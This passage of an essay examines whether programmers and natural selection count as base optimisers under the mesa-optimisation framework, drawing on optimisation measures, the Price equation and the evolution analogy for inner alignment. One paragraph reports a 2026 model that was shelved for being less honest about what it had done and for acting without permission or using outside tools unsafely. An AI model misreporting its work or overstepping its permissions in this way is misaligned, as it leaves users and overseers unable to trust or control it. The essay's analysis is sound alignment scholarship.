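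The example answers Barnett's point about people quite well. The 2019 definition doesn't say how much of the time a system has to search, so a person who compares ways of paying off a debt meets it at least while comparing them. The example doesn't answer his point about the key-seeking agent, which never searches and can still pursue the wrong thing, and so Barnett preferred a term that covers harmful generalisation in general. Another commenter added that the definition affects which remedy people choose, because a tool that looks for an objective in a network's parameters might work on a system that resembled Alice and fail on one that resembled Bob.

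### Six systems under each definition

The definitions diverge most clearly over a lookup table. Suppose a firm runs A* from every junction in town to every address, records the first turn of each route, and gives its driver the table. The van will follow the same routes as a van with A* on board, but nothing on board compares routes.

The proposers discussed some of the cases below themselves. The other verdicts come from applying their definitions.

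| System | Searches by an explicit objective (2019) | Solves an optimisation problem | Steers its surroundings | Selection or control | Returns to a target when disturbed | Easy to re-aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | Yes | Yes | No | Selection | Some kinds | Yes |
| A* | Yes | Yes | No | Selection | Barely | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | No | Selection | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | Control | Yes, with its room | No |
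| Lookup table | No | No | If it guides actions | Control, if it guides actions | If it guides actions | No |
| Person | Disputed | At times | Yes | Control, with some search inside | Yes, with their surroundings | Yes |

SAT solvers vary in robustness. Some flip one variable after another until the formula is true, and these recover if somebody changes a variable halfway through. Others keep a record of the combinations they have ruled out, and a false entry there can make them miss a solution. The thermostat fails the re-aiming test because its dial only changes the target temperature. To re-aim the lookup table, the firm would have to rewrite it entry by entry.

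Under the 2019 definition, hand-written optimisers include A*, SAT solvers, gradient descent and chess programs that look ahead. Skalse's solving sense also includes a program that finds a minimum by algebra, without trying any candidates. Most of the same programs pass the re-aiming test, as long as one can separate the search from the goal. Demski's usage is the broadest. He wanted "optimisation" to cover both selection and control, which adds thermostats and missile guidance. On Flint's account, gradient descent is an optimiser, but a single run of A* hardly qualifies.

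Premise 3 fails for A* only if an optimiser must do more, such as steer its surroundings in Skalse's second sense. SAT solvers and gradient descent would then not count as optimisers either, at least until someone connects them to a system that acts on their answers. But a thermostat's control program would count once it was running a heater, and a programmer can write one with little more than a comparison between two temperatures.

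## Whether a programmer is a base optimiser

Even if A* is an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser only if another optimiser found it. In the four-premise argument, that other optimiser is the programmer, who supposedly searches through possible programs. Hubinger and colleagues mostly had simple algorithms in mind as base optimisers, though they allowed that some of their points also apply when the base optimiser is an intelligent agent. How many of those points apply to a programmer depends on how the programmer chooses a program.

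### The two-level equation

Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship between the two optimisers in two lines:

θ* = arg max over θ of E(O_base(π_θ))

π_θ = arg max over π of E(O_mesa(π | θ))

Here θ stands for the parameters of the learned algorithm, as in the formula for gradient descent, and θ* for the parameters that the base optimiser settles on. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and π_θ is the policy that the algorithm follows when its parameters are θ. O_base is the base objective and O_mesa the mesa-objective. E means the expected value, which is an average over the situations that may come up. "Arg max" means the option that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. The second line includes "| θ" because the mesa-objective is stored in the parameters and may change when they do.

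In the bottom line of the equation, the mesa-optimiser adopts the policy that scores best on its own mesa-objective, given its parameters. In the top line, the base optimiser chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. O_mesa does not appear in the top line. It affects the base optimiser's choice only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy get the same score.

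This is selection by output, which means choosing an algorithm by how well its results score, without inspecting or specifying its objective. The equation idealises this process somewhat by assuming that the mesa-optimiser finds the best possible policy for its objective and that the base optimiser finds the best possible parameters. In practice, training also scores policies only on the training data.

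In an example from the paper, pressing a button during training always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards light. One mesa-optimiser maximises light and another maximises button presses. Both press the button as often as they can, so they score the same. The training environment contains a clue: the reward arrives ten seconds after the press, so it must come from the lamp. But a base optimiser that selects by output can't use this clue to favour the mesa-optimiser that maximises light, because the two behave identically.

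A programmer who had written both controllers could tell them apart immediately, because one program would add up presses and the other would add up light. The programmer can read the objective in the second line of the equation and use it to choose between the controllers.

This does not disqualify the programmer under the paper's definitions. Hubinger and colleagues discuss "internals-based selection", in which the base optimiser also takes account of how a learned algorithm works inside. Engineers already do a little of this when they add a penalty for large parameters, but the penalty reveals nothing about what a network aims at. In the extreme case that Hubinger and colleagues imagine, the base optimiser would reason about the learned algorithm, or prove things about it, before accepting it. In 2019 they judged such methods out of reach for neural networks, mainly because people could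 not yet read the networks well enough. For a short program such as A*, reading the code and proving things about it is ordinary work.

So a base optimiser can know the mesa-objective. The equation describes the base optimisers of machine learning, and a programmer may be a better-informed kind. But the definition does require a search through algorithms, and some programmers hardly search.

### Derivation, trial and error, and breeding

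Consider four people who each end up with something that does a job:

| Person | Candidates | What settles the choice | What the person knows about the result's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives an algorithm from a proof | Often only one | The proof | All of it, because the proof starts from it |
| Tries variants until the tests pass | Programs the person wrote | The test results | Usually a lot, from writing the code |
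| Keeps the best of 20 trained models | 20 neural networks | Scores on examples held back from training | Only what the scores suggest |
| Breeds animals | Each new generation | How well each animal does the job | Only what the animals' behaviour suggests |

The first person might want shortest routes and realise, before writing any code, that a search can stop early if it uses an estimate that is never too high. They can prove this on paper and write the program without comparing it with any other program. Nothing in this process corresponds to the top line of the equation. The person started with the objective in the bottom line and worked out a procedure that achieves it.

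Finding a proof is probably a search too, because people try one line of argument, get stuck and try another. But they are searching through steps in a proof, and a base optimiser has to search through algorithms. The case for calling the person a base optimiser is stronger when they sketch several algorithms and try to prove that each is correct. That would be internals-based selection in the extreme form that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

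The second person is much more like a base optimiser, and resembles the programmer who chose the delivery planner. This person differs slightly from the equation by stopping at the first program that passes, which may not be the best one. Gradient descent rarely finds the best possible parameters either, so this difference can't matter much.

A more serious difficulty is that the 2019 definition requires an optimiser to have its objective explicitly represented inside it, and Barnett doubted that human brains meet this condition. However, a programmer's tests are written down, so if the optimiser is the programmer together with the tests, it does contain an explicit representation of its objective. The case for counting a programmer as an optimiser is weaker if they simply keep whichever version feels right.

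The tests measure programs' output, but the programmer doesn't rely on the tests alone. A programmer who wants short routes will write variants that look for short routes, so their knowledge of the objective affects which candidates exist. This stops being true if the programmer asks an AI system for code, runs the tests and keeps whatever passes without reading it.

The top line of the equation describes the choice among the 20 trained models almost exactly. The engineer trains the same network 20 times from different random starting parameters, tests each result and keeps the one with the highest score, so θ has only 20 possible values. If two of the networks had different mesa-objectives but behaved identically on the test examples, the engineer would have no reason to prefer either. Gradient descent found each of the 20 candidates and the engineer chose among them, so the chosen network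 has two base optimisers.

A breeder of sheepdogs is in a similar position. Suppose one dog likes keeping the flock together, another likes the shepherd's praise, and both herd equally well. A breeder who looks only at the herding will breed from both, though the dogs may behave very differently when the shepherd is away. The breeder selects animals rather than algorithms, but evolution also selects whole organisms, and Hubinger and colleagues treat it as having selected brains. The breeder is closer to gradient descent than most programmers are, because a breeder cannot write or read a dog's objective, whereas a programmer can usually do both for an algorithm.

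Premise 1 is therefore true of some programmers and false, or at least strained, for others. Suppose two people independently wrote the same A* program, one by proof and the other by trying variants. Oddly, the second program would be a mesa-optimiser and the first would not, even though the two would run identically. A defender of the argument can avoid this by letting "search" cover every deliberate way of arriving at a program. But this broader sense no longer captures what made base optimisers worrying, which was that they could find an algorithm without anyone knowing what it aimed at.

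### Optimisation power in bits

One might hope to settle the matter by measuring how much optimising the programmer did. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), starts from a list of possible outcomes and an order of preference among them. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and divides by the total. The smaller this share, the more optimisation took place:

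optimisation power in bits = log₂(1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good)

A result that only half of the outcomes can match is worth 1 bit. The best of 20 random draws is typically a result that about one draw in 20 would match, so the engineer who keeps the best of 20 models contributes about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), though the exact figure varies with luck. Doubling the number of models would add only one more bit. A one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits and would take about a million random draws to reach.

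Suppose that only one program in a million finds routes as well as A*. One person finds such a program by testing random candidates on a fast computer, which takes about a million attempts. Another proves in an afternoon what the program has to look like and writes it down. Both score about 20 bits, because the formula depends only on how rare the result is, not on how each person found it.

One reader of the post complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. Someone replied that it isn't supposed to describe how hard a problem is for a particular kind of search, since a problem that is easy for one mind may be too hard for another. A later commenter suggested using "power" for a mind's effect on the world and "effort" for the work its search takes. In those terms, the two people in the example have the same power but use very different amounts of effort.

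Dividing the measure by time doesn't help much. Richard Kennaway asked, in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, whether the measure should be bits per second. He also pointed out that this rate would rise with the speed of the hardware, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent. The person with the fast computer might also have a higher rate than the person with the proof, even though only the person with the proof understood the problem.

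The number of bits also depends on what one compares the result with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, uses a default distribution for this comparison, meaning the outcomes one would expect if nobody acted or if somebody took a default action. It is hard to say what this distribution would be for a programmer. The delivery programmer chose one program from a shortlist of three, which comes to about 1.6 bits. The same choice comes to vastly more bits when compared with random strings of characters, almost none of which would even run.

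Yudkowsky similarly noted that people hardly count a solution as an achievement if it is obvious to them, even though a chimpanzee might find it very hard to reach. If most of the optimisation lies in thinking of A* at all, and very little in preferring it to the other two programs, then the visible search through the shortlist is only a small part of what the programmer did. Barnett made much the same point about people who weigh only three or four options.

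Hubinger and colleagues use bits for another purpose, which is to ask how the work divides between the base optimiser and the algorithm it finds. They measure optimisation power by how many times an optimiser can halve the space of options. Suppose that the base optimiser has P bits to spend on N different situations, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend all of them on tuning a fixed response to each situation, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a searcher that contributes x bits afresh every time. Each situation then receives

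(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose a programmer has 100 bits of optimisation to allocate, and writing a planner that adds 10 bits per town uses 40 of them. With two towns, hand-tuned routes give each town 50 bits, while the planner gives each town 60 ÷ 2 + 10 = 40. With 20 towns, hand-tuned routes give each town 5 bits, while the planner gives each town 3 + 10 = 13. The programmer should therefore tune the routes by hand for two towns and write the planner for 20. Yudkowsky describes the same division of labour in the case of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers did their optimisation once, while the machine had to search again in every game.

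Hubinger and colleagues meant this as a toy model of training, but it applies unchanged to programmers. That supports comparing a programmer to a base optimiser, at least in their reasons for producing an optimiser. It does not show that the programmer searched for the planner, because the sum is the same if the programmer derived the planner instead. P is also not quite Yudkowsky's measure. Hubinger and colleagues take it to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps, which makes it closer to effort.

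### The engineer as meta-optimiser

Engineers who build neural networks do search, but often one level above the base optimiser. The essay that adds the engineer as a third optimiser calls them a meta-optimiser, because they do by hand what an automatic meta-optimiser would do. The same engineer can also be a base optimiser, depending on the task. Trying several step sizes is meta-optimisation, because it searches through versions of gradient descent, while comparing 20 finished networks is base optimisation, because it searches through learned algorithms. In an ordinary project, engineers often switch between the two, since they judge a step size by the networks it produces.

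The essay was mainly meant to correct a mistake about forecasts. A person might accept that a network which runs its own search would have the lowest possible loss, and still think that gradient descent will never find one. The region of parameter settings that produces such a network might be extremely small, perhaps too small for a computer's rounded numbers to represent reliably. Or bad settings might surround it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this second possibility as a problem of "reachability". Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path along which performance improves more or less continuously, and there may be no such path because half of a search algorithm may be useless.

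Another doubt is whether a feed-forward network can perform a strong search. Such a search seems to need repetition, but information passes through the network's layers only once, in one direction. The essay's author doesn't share this doubt, because a language model produces its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and works from what it has already produced, which seems close enough to repetition.

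These obstacles all come from a particular training set-up, which engineers can change. A long-range forecast therefore has to account for what engineers will want and how long they will keep trying, as well as what gradient descent finds in present-day networks.

The argument is sound if we also assume that the most capable systems will be optimisers. The essay's author thinks this likely. Hubinger and colleagues think it depends on the task, and give noughts and crosses as a game in which simple rules are enough for perfect play. Engineers mostly select for capability, not for search itself. If a large enough set of rules of thumb performs as well as a search and uses less computation, engineers' trial and error will favour the rules of thumb. Engineers can also select against systems they consider dangerous. The essay's author acknowledges this, but adds that many engineers don't share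 the concern.

OpenAI rejected a more capable model in September 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release after internal tests. The Wall Street Journal's report, which appears in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), gives the reasons. Although the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

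This was selection by output, because OpenAI's staff tested how the model behaved and the company used the results to decide whether to release it. It was also weak selection in Yudkowsky's terms. If half of all candidate models would fail such a test, passing it amounts to 1 bit of selection. The staff also had no single number to maximise. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the permitted scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, and somebody had to judge whether this made up for the rest of its behaviour.

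Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI then planned to find out what had caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model. Nearly two months later it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The engineers resembled the person with the proof in that they planned to look for the cause of the failure instead of drawing another candidate at random. This does not establish whether GPT-6.1 Astra was a mesa-optimiser, because the reported tests concerned its behaviour, and a network could fail them with or without an internal search.

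### Counting the creation process

If a system's behaviour depends so much on the people who made it, perhaps we should analyse the two together. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes up this question for agents, which it defines as systems that would switch to another policy if their actions had different effects.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it chose 75% of the time and slips to the opposite one 25% of the time. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If somebody then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that can learn this from repeated trials will start choosing left. This adaptation makes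 it an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall will carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, so it counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process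 that created them.

The delivery planner fits this account well. If somebody closes a road and updates the map, the planner chooses another route without the programmer's help. If traffic slows the high street, the planner keeps the same route, because it counts only kilometres. A programmer who had known about the traffic would have written a different planner. The planner alone therefore adapts to changes in distance, while the planner and programmer together adapt to changes in speed. Distance is the mesa-objective from the earlier example and speed is the base objective. We can identify both by asking what each system would adapt to, without looking for a search in the programmer's head.

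For the same reason, this test puts the person who derives an algorithm in the same class as the person who tries variants. Each would have written a different program if the roads had worked differently. *Discovering Agents* therefore gives good grounds for the part of premise 1 that says programmers choose programs for their effects. It does not support the other part, that they do so by searching, because agents in this sense need not search.

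*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies a weakness in Kenton and colleagues' method, which looks for agents in causal diagrams that contain extra "mechanism" variables for things like the mouse's decision rule and how slippery the ice is. Their algorithm finds an agent only when the diagram includes these variables, although the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same situation. The later paper drops the extra variables and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure, based on how accurately a goal predicts what a system does. A continuous measure is better suited to comparing the four people, but someone still has to decide whether to measure the planner alone or together with its programmer, and the two measurements can differ.

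## Whether evolution is a base optimiser

Evolution has no aims, unlike a programmer, who can write theirs down as tests. Hubinger and colleagues still use it as their example of a base optimiser outside machine learning. The argument about A* depends only on the programmer, so it would hold even if they were wrong about evolution. But evolution is a good test of how loosely the term "base optimiser" can be used.

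### The analogy and its caveat

The analogy compares selection for inclusive genetic fitness to training, and human brains to networks that search for ways to reach their own goals, although Barnett doubts that people fit this description. Fitness is not among those goals. Few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

Astral Codex Ten suggests why the two differ. Apes could feel lust but could not understand what a gene is, so selection could favour a sex drive but not a wish to spread one's genes. The sex drive led to children reliably enough until people had contraceptives, much as the preference for red things in the maze worked until the doors changed colour.

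In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution only as an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". Evolution could make the idea clear as an analogy without meeting the paper's own definition. It would have to meet that definition to be an existence proof, because an existence proof has to be a real case in which a base optimiser produced a mesa-optimiser with a different objective.

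### No stored objective

A base optimiser needs an explicitly represented objective. When gradient descent trains a network, the objective is the loss written in the code, and when a breeder selects sheepdogs, it is the breeder's idea of a good sheepdog. Natural selection has no such objective. A hare that outruns foxes leaves more young than a slower one, but no part of the process ranks the two hares or contains a formula for fitness.

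In a computer program that imitates evolution, the programmer writes a scoring function, and the program scores each candidate and copies the best ones. In nature, reproduction is both the score and the copying, so there is no separate objective to consult. If births and deaths counted as a physical representation of fitness, then a river would also represent the lowest route to the sea, and requiring an objective to be "explicitly" represented would exclude almost nothing.

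On a strict reading, therefore, evolution isn't an optimiser, so it can't be a base optimiser. This means people aren't mesa-optimisers relative to it, even if they are optimisers.

The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but accepts that one can restate the analogy without assuming otherwise. In that version, evolution corresponds to a loss function that people don't want to minimise, so by analogy AI systems won't want to minimise their own loss functions.

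Most of Hubinger and colleagues' concern still applies under this version, because selection by output can work without a formula that measures results. The example of evolution still shows that a process which never inspects goals can produce creatures with goals of their own, but not that an optimiser in the strict sense has ever done so.

### The Price equation

Even without a stored objective, selection might behave as if it had one. Biologists often approach this question through an equation that George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, derived after he turned to evolutionary theory. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, presents it as a statement about how the average of any trait changes between parents and offspring:

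Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, such as its height, and Δz̄ is the change in the average value from one generation to the next. The parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Δz is the difference in the trait between the parent and its offspring, and E means the average over all parents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Gardner calls Cov(w, z) the selection term and E(wΔz) the transmission term.

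Suppose four plants reproduce without mating, and each offspring grows 2 cm shorter than its parent because the soil has become poorer:

| Plant | Height z (cm) | Offspring | Relative fitness w | w × z | Height of each offspring (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 28 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 38 |

The parents' average height is 25 cm, and the average of w × z is 125 ÷ 4 = 31.25. Since w always averages 1, the selection term is 31.25 − 25 = 6.25. The transmission term is −2, so the average height rises by 4.25 cm to 29.25 cm. Averaging the eight offspring's heights directly gives the same answer.

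The equation would still hold if z were the number of spots on each leaf, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. For the same reason, it can't predict which plants will do well. Gardner reports that some critics compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". He replies that a child who is new to football needs that information, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection in general. But its generality makes it a poor test of whether something is an optimiser. Gardner notes that people have applied it outside biology, even in cosmology, and this doesn't show that the universe has an objective.

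Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by a slope, the slope of the best straight line through a graph of fitness against the trait. In the example, the variance is 125 and the slope is 0.05 per centimetre, which again gives 6.25. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a number that controls the size of the step. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses this resemblance to write selection, gradient descent and many other methods in one form:

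Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope, and the metric M rescales the step. The bias b covers changes from other sources, such as the poorer soil, and ξ is random noise. Frank says that this is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. Two processes can therefore share the form without having similar mechanisms.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes a stronger claim, that gradient descent with the right kind of noise is a faithful simulation of evolution. The proof concerns a large population that reproduces without mating. Grimmer divides it into small lineages, each of which moves up the local slope of fitness by an amount that depends on its variance, and also drifts at random. For a single trait, the variance of this drift must be approximately

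μ² − (V_next − V_now)

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each generation and V is the variance within the lineage. If mutation adds 4 and the lineage's variance rises from 10 to 11, the drift must have a variance of 3. Grimmer finds that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs only this noise to qualify, while Adam also needs a small change to its momentum term.

The result undermines the common view that evolution is trial and error with no gradient to follow. But human ancestors reproduced sexually, and sex breaks up combinations of genes that Grimmer's lineages pass on almost intact. The simulation also needs a programmer to supply a fitness function. Grimmer shows that the two processes can take the same steps, but this doesn't settle whether evolution meets the 2019 definition, which depends on what a system contains.

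### What selection can be said to maximise

If z in the Price equation is fitness, measured as the number of offspring, the selection term becomes the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Ronald Fisher drew on the same relationship in 1930 for his "fundamental theorem of natural selection". A variance is never negative, so the selection term never lowers average fitness. But the transmission term can be negative and can outweigh the selection term, so average fitness can still fall.

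Suppose the trees in a wood reproduce without mating, and a tall tree always leaves two more seeds than a short one. Tall trees also cast shade, so every tree leaves fewer seeds as tall trees become more common. When all the trees are short, each leaves 10 seeds. When half are tall, the tall ones leave 9 each and the short ones 7, an average of 8. If every seed has the same chance of growing, 9 out of 16 trees in the next generation will be tall.

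The variance in fitness is 1, so the selection term is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125. The extra shade reduces every tree's output by 0.375 seeds, so the transmission term is −0.375, and the average falls from 8 to 7.75. The average keeps falling until all the trees are tall and each leaves 6 seeds, which is the lowest average any mixture of these trees can have.

Fisher's theorem remains true, but it covers only part of the change in mean fitness. As *Causal attribution by the chain rule* explains, it lets gene frequencies change but holds the genes' average effects at their initial values. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, objects to calling this part of the change "the change due to selection", because selection often alters those effects too. In the wood, for example, selection made tall trees more common, which caused the shade.

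Birch separates claims about average fitness from claims about each individual's fitness. The wood ends with the lowest average fitness, but a short tree among tall ones would leave only 4 seeds, so being tall maximises each tree's fitness given its neighbours. Many ecologists have something like this in mind when they treat animals as if each were trying to maximise its fitness.

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to derive this way of thinking from the mathematics of gene frequencies, beginning with *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999). According to Birch, Grafen later proved that if every individual is doing as well as the feasible options allow, selection has no fitness differences to act on and would favour no feasible alternative. The converse also holds. The original proofs assumed no mutation and no effect of other organisms'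 traits on an individual's fitness, so they would not apply to the wood. Grafen later allowed for social behaviour by replacing an individual's own number of offspring with inclusive fitness.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show where evolution stops. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B, and animals with one of each do best. If every animal is AB, all are equally fit and none could do better. But when they mate at random, about a quarter of their young are AA and a quarter BB, so the population immediately leaves its optimum. A population can also be stable away from its optimum, as with the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria and two cause anaemia, and the population can settle at a mixture in which many people are far from the best possible condition.

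Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede the technical difficulties but argue that the study of social behaviour could hardly do without inclusive fitness. That seems a fair defence of it as a research tool, but it is a weaker reason to treat inclusive fitness as evolution's base objective. Selection can change what counts as fit, whereas a loss function stays the same while gradient descent changes the parameters. No general theorem identifies a quantity that selection always increases. Birch suggests looking for particular traits that evolved under conditions in which selection does maximise something.

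Grafen also treats the organism, rather than evolution, as the maximiser. If people acted as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, the base and mesa-objectives would closely agree, but the 2019 analogy depends on their disagreeing. *The purpose of adaptation* avoids this conflict by treating fitness as what organisms appear designed for, whether or not they achieve it. In the 2019 vocabulary, fitness would be a person's purpose but not their goal.

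### The information funnel

Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, whereas natural selection shapes a brain indirectly, by changing which genes are common. Those genes guide the growth of a brain that then learns from experience. Everything selection contributes to the brain has to pass through the genome, which carries limited information.

*Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025) estimates that the two genomes are about 98.6% identical where they align, with 44 million differences. The compared sequence must therefore be about 3.1 billion base pairs long (44 million ÷ 0.014). There are four kinds of base pair, so each can carry at most 2 bits, for a total of about 6.3 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Common estimates give the human brain about 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit each, these would hold about 16,000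 times as much information as the genome.

The genome therefore can't list the connections. It can only contain something like a recipe for growing a brain, along with drives and rules for learning. The human recipe also didn't need to be very different from that of other apes. If half of the 44 million differences arose on the human side, at most 22 million mutations separate people from the last ancestor they shared with chimpanzees, and most of those probably have no effect on survival.

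A base optimiser is supposed to search through algorithms, but evolution selected between recipes for brains, and each person's planning also depends on what that person has learned. Nobody inherits a plan for paying off a mortgage, for example, though people could still inherit a general ability to search, since a short program can specify a search. The adult brain is therefore a poor match for a network whose parameters gradient descent has set one by one.

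### Engineers in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes (2021) proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training a network, learning within a lifetime to the training itself, and evolution to the engineers.

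| In biology | Counterpart in the 2019 analogy | Counterpart for Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers |
| Learning within a lifetime | Something the trained network does | Gradient descent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network's behaviour | The trained network's behaviour |

On this view, the base optimiser of an adult's mind is the learning process in the brain, and its base objective is whatever the brain's reward system responds to. In the contraception example, a person who enjoys sex and avoids pregnancy has learned what the reward system rewards. The mismatch is between that reward and fitness, so it resembles an engineer's badly chosen reward, which is a failure of outer alignment. In the 2019 analogy, the same behaviour is a failure of inner alignment.

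Byrnes mainly wanted to forecast how people would build AGI. He rejected the picture in which an automated search does most of the design work and produces a finished AGI that its makers can't understand. People invented flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, then building and testing designs, rather than by breeding machines over many generations. Byrnes expected people to develop learning algorithms in a similar way, because automated search is best at finding algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles.

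He also claimed that people had invented every learning algorithm his readers would have heard of. This was a little too strong even then, and he added a note accepting that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learns in a sense as it reads a text. The learned optimisers described earlier are another partial exception, although people chose their basic design.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, uses a similar mapping to argue against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities that leaves safety methods behind. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a short time while human genes hardly changed. Pope's explanation is that learning is much faster than selection. He conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates per second over 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates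 in the time selection takes to make one. In most species, he argues, death wipes out everything the brain has learned, but human culture saves some of it. If culture saved only one part in 10,000, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

AI developers don't delete billions of steps of learning after every adjustment to the training code, so Pope sees no similar wasted learning that an AI system could start using. Some experiments do put one learning process inside another, but in the example he cites, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, far less than a billion times.

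Pope also regards ancestral and modern people as separate training runs on different data, because each modern brain has learned in modern surroundings from birth. Pope therefore denies that modern people are like a trained agent in a new maze.

### Replies to the rival mapping

The point about separate training runs is right about what each person learns, but less convincing about what they inherit. Selection shaped the human sex drive and taste for sugar among people who had no contraceptives or soft drinks, and modern people are born with much the same drives. For those drives, the modern world is a new environment. A defender of the 2019 analogy can therefore treat the inherited recipe for a brain as the learned algorithm and still say that its environment has changed, although such a recipe isn't obviously an optimiser.

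Pope's account also oversimplifies how other species learn. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching others, so death doesn't erase everything that animals learn. Culture may still have made the difference for people, but only if that is because human culture accumulates so much more.

One reply to Pope's essay disputes his conclusion that we should stop citing evolution in AI forecasts altogether once we understand the mechanism behind human progress and see that it doesn't apply to AI. Forecasters constantly compare new cases with old ones whose mechanisms they understand and which differ in some way, so ruling out such comparisons would leave very few. The objection is fair but incomplete, because a comparison is weaker when the cause of the old result is missing from the new case, and Pope names a specific cause that is missing.

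Others defend a more modest use of evolution. They use people to illustrate that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it, without inferring that AI systems will be misaligned because people are misaligned with evolution. The funnel and the differences in speed do little to weaken this claim, because it doesn't depend on how closely brains resemble networks. However, the claim doesn't establish how often training will have the same result. Byrnes himself expected very difficult inner alignment problems under either mapping.

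### Did evolution find A*?

Suppose that evolution is a base optimiser, contrary to the strict reading, and that it found the programmers who found A*. One could conclude either that evolution found A* through the programmers or that it found only the programmers.

Astral Codex Ten discusses a similar chain, in which a man builds a spreadsheet that adds up the good qualities of women he might date and works out whom he should flirt with. The essay describes evolution as delegating part of its problem to his brain, which delegated part of it to the spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet became sentient, it would be a mesa-optimiser relative to the man and a "mesa-mesa-optimizer relative to evolution". (The 2019 definition doesn't mention sentience, so a spreadsheet that compares candidates by a score could qualify without it.)

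The argument that evolution found A* starts from this idea of delegation. Selection favoured brains that could solve new problems, and people used that ability to invent A*. Similarly, when a network trained by gradient descent plans a route, people readily credit the training, even though no training step considered that route. And if evolution and the programmer can count as a single base optimiser, like the earlier AI services in Drexler's chain, then evolution at least shares the credit for finding A*.

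The argument against calling evolution the base optimiser is that a base optimiser searches through algorithms according to its objective, and A* was never among evolution's candidates. By contrast, evolution did select the procedure by which a spider builds a web. Spiders inherited different versions of that procedure, and those whose versions caught more flies left more young. Researchers devised A* in the 1960s and did not inherit it or any rival to it. If A* had returned the longest route instead of the shortest, they would have rejected it within days, without any change in human genes. Hubinger and colleagues themselves describe the building of computers as completely novel from the perspective of evolution.

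The two answers rely on different relations, one like ancestry and the other like parenthood. My parent's parent is my ancestor but not my parent. Evolution is part of the history of A*, as an ancestor would be, and we can establish that without the theory of mesa-optimisation. Being found by a search according to an objective is more like parenthood, because it holds between neighbours in the chain from evolution to A* and has to be shown separately for any pair further apart.

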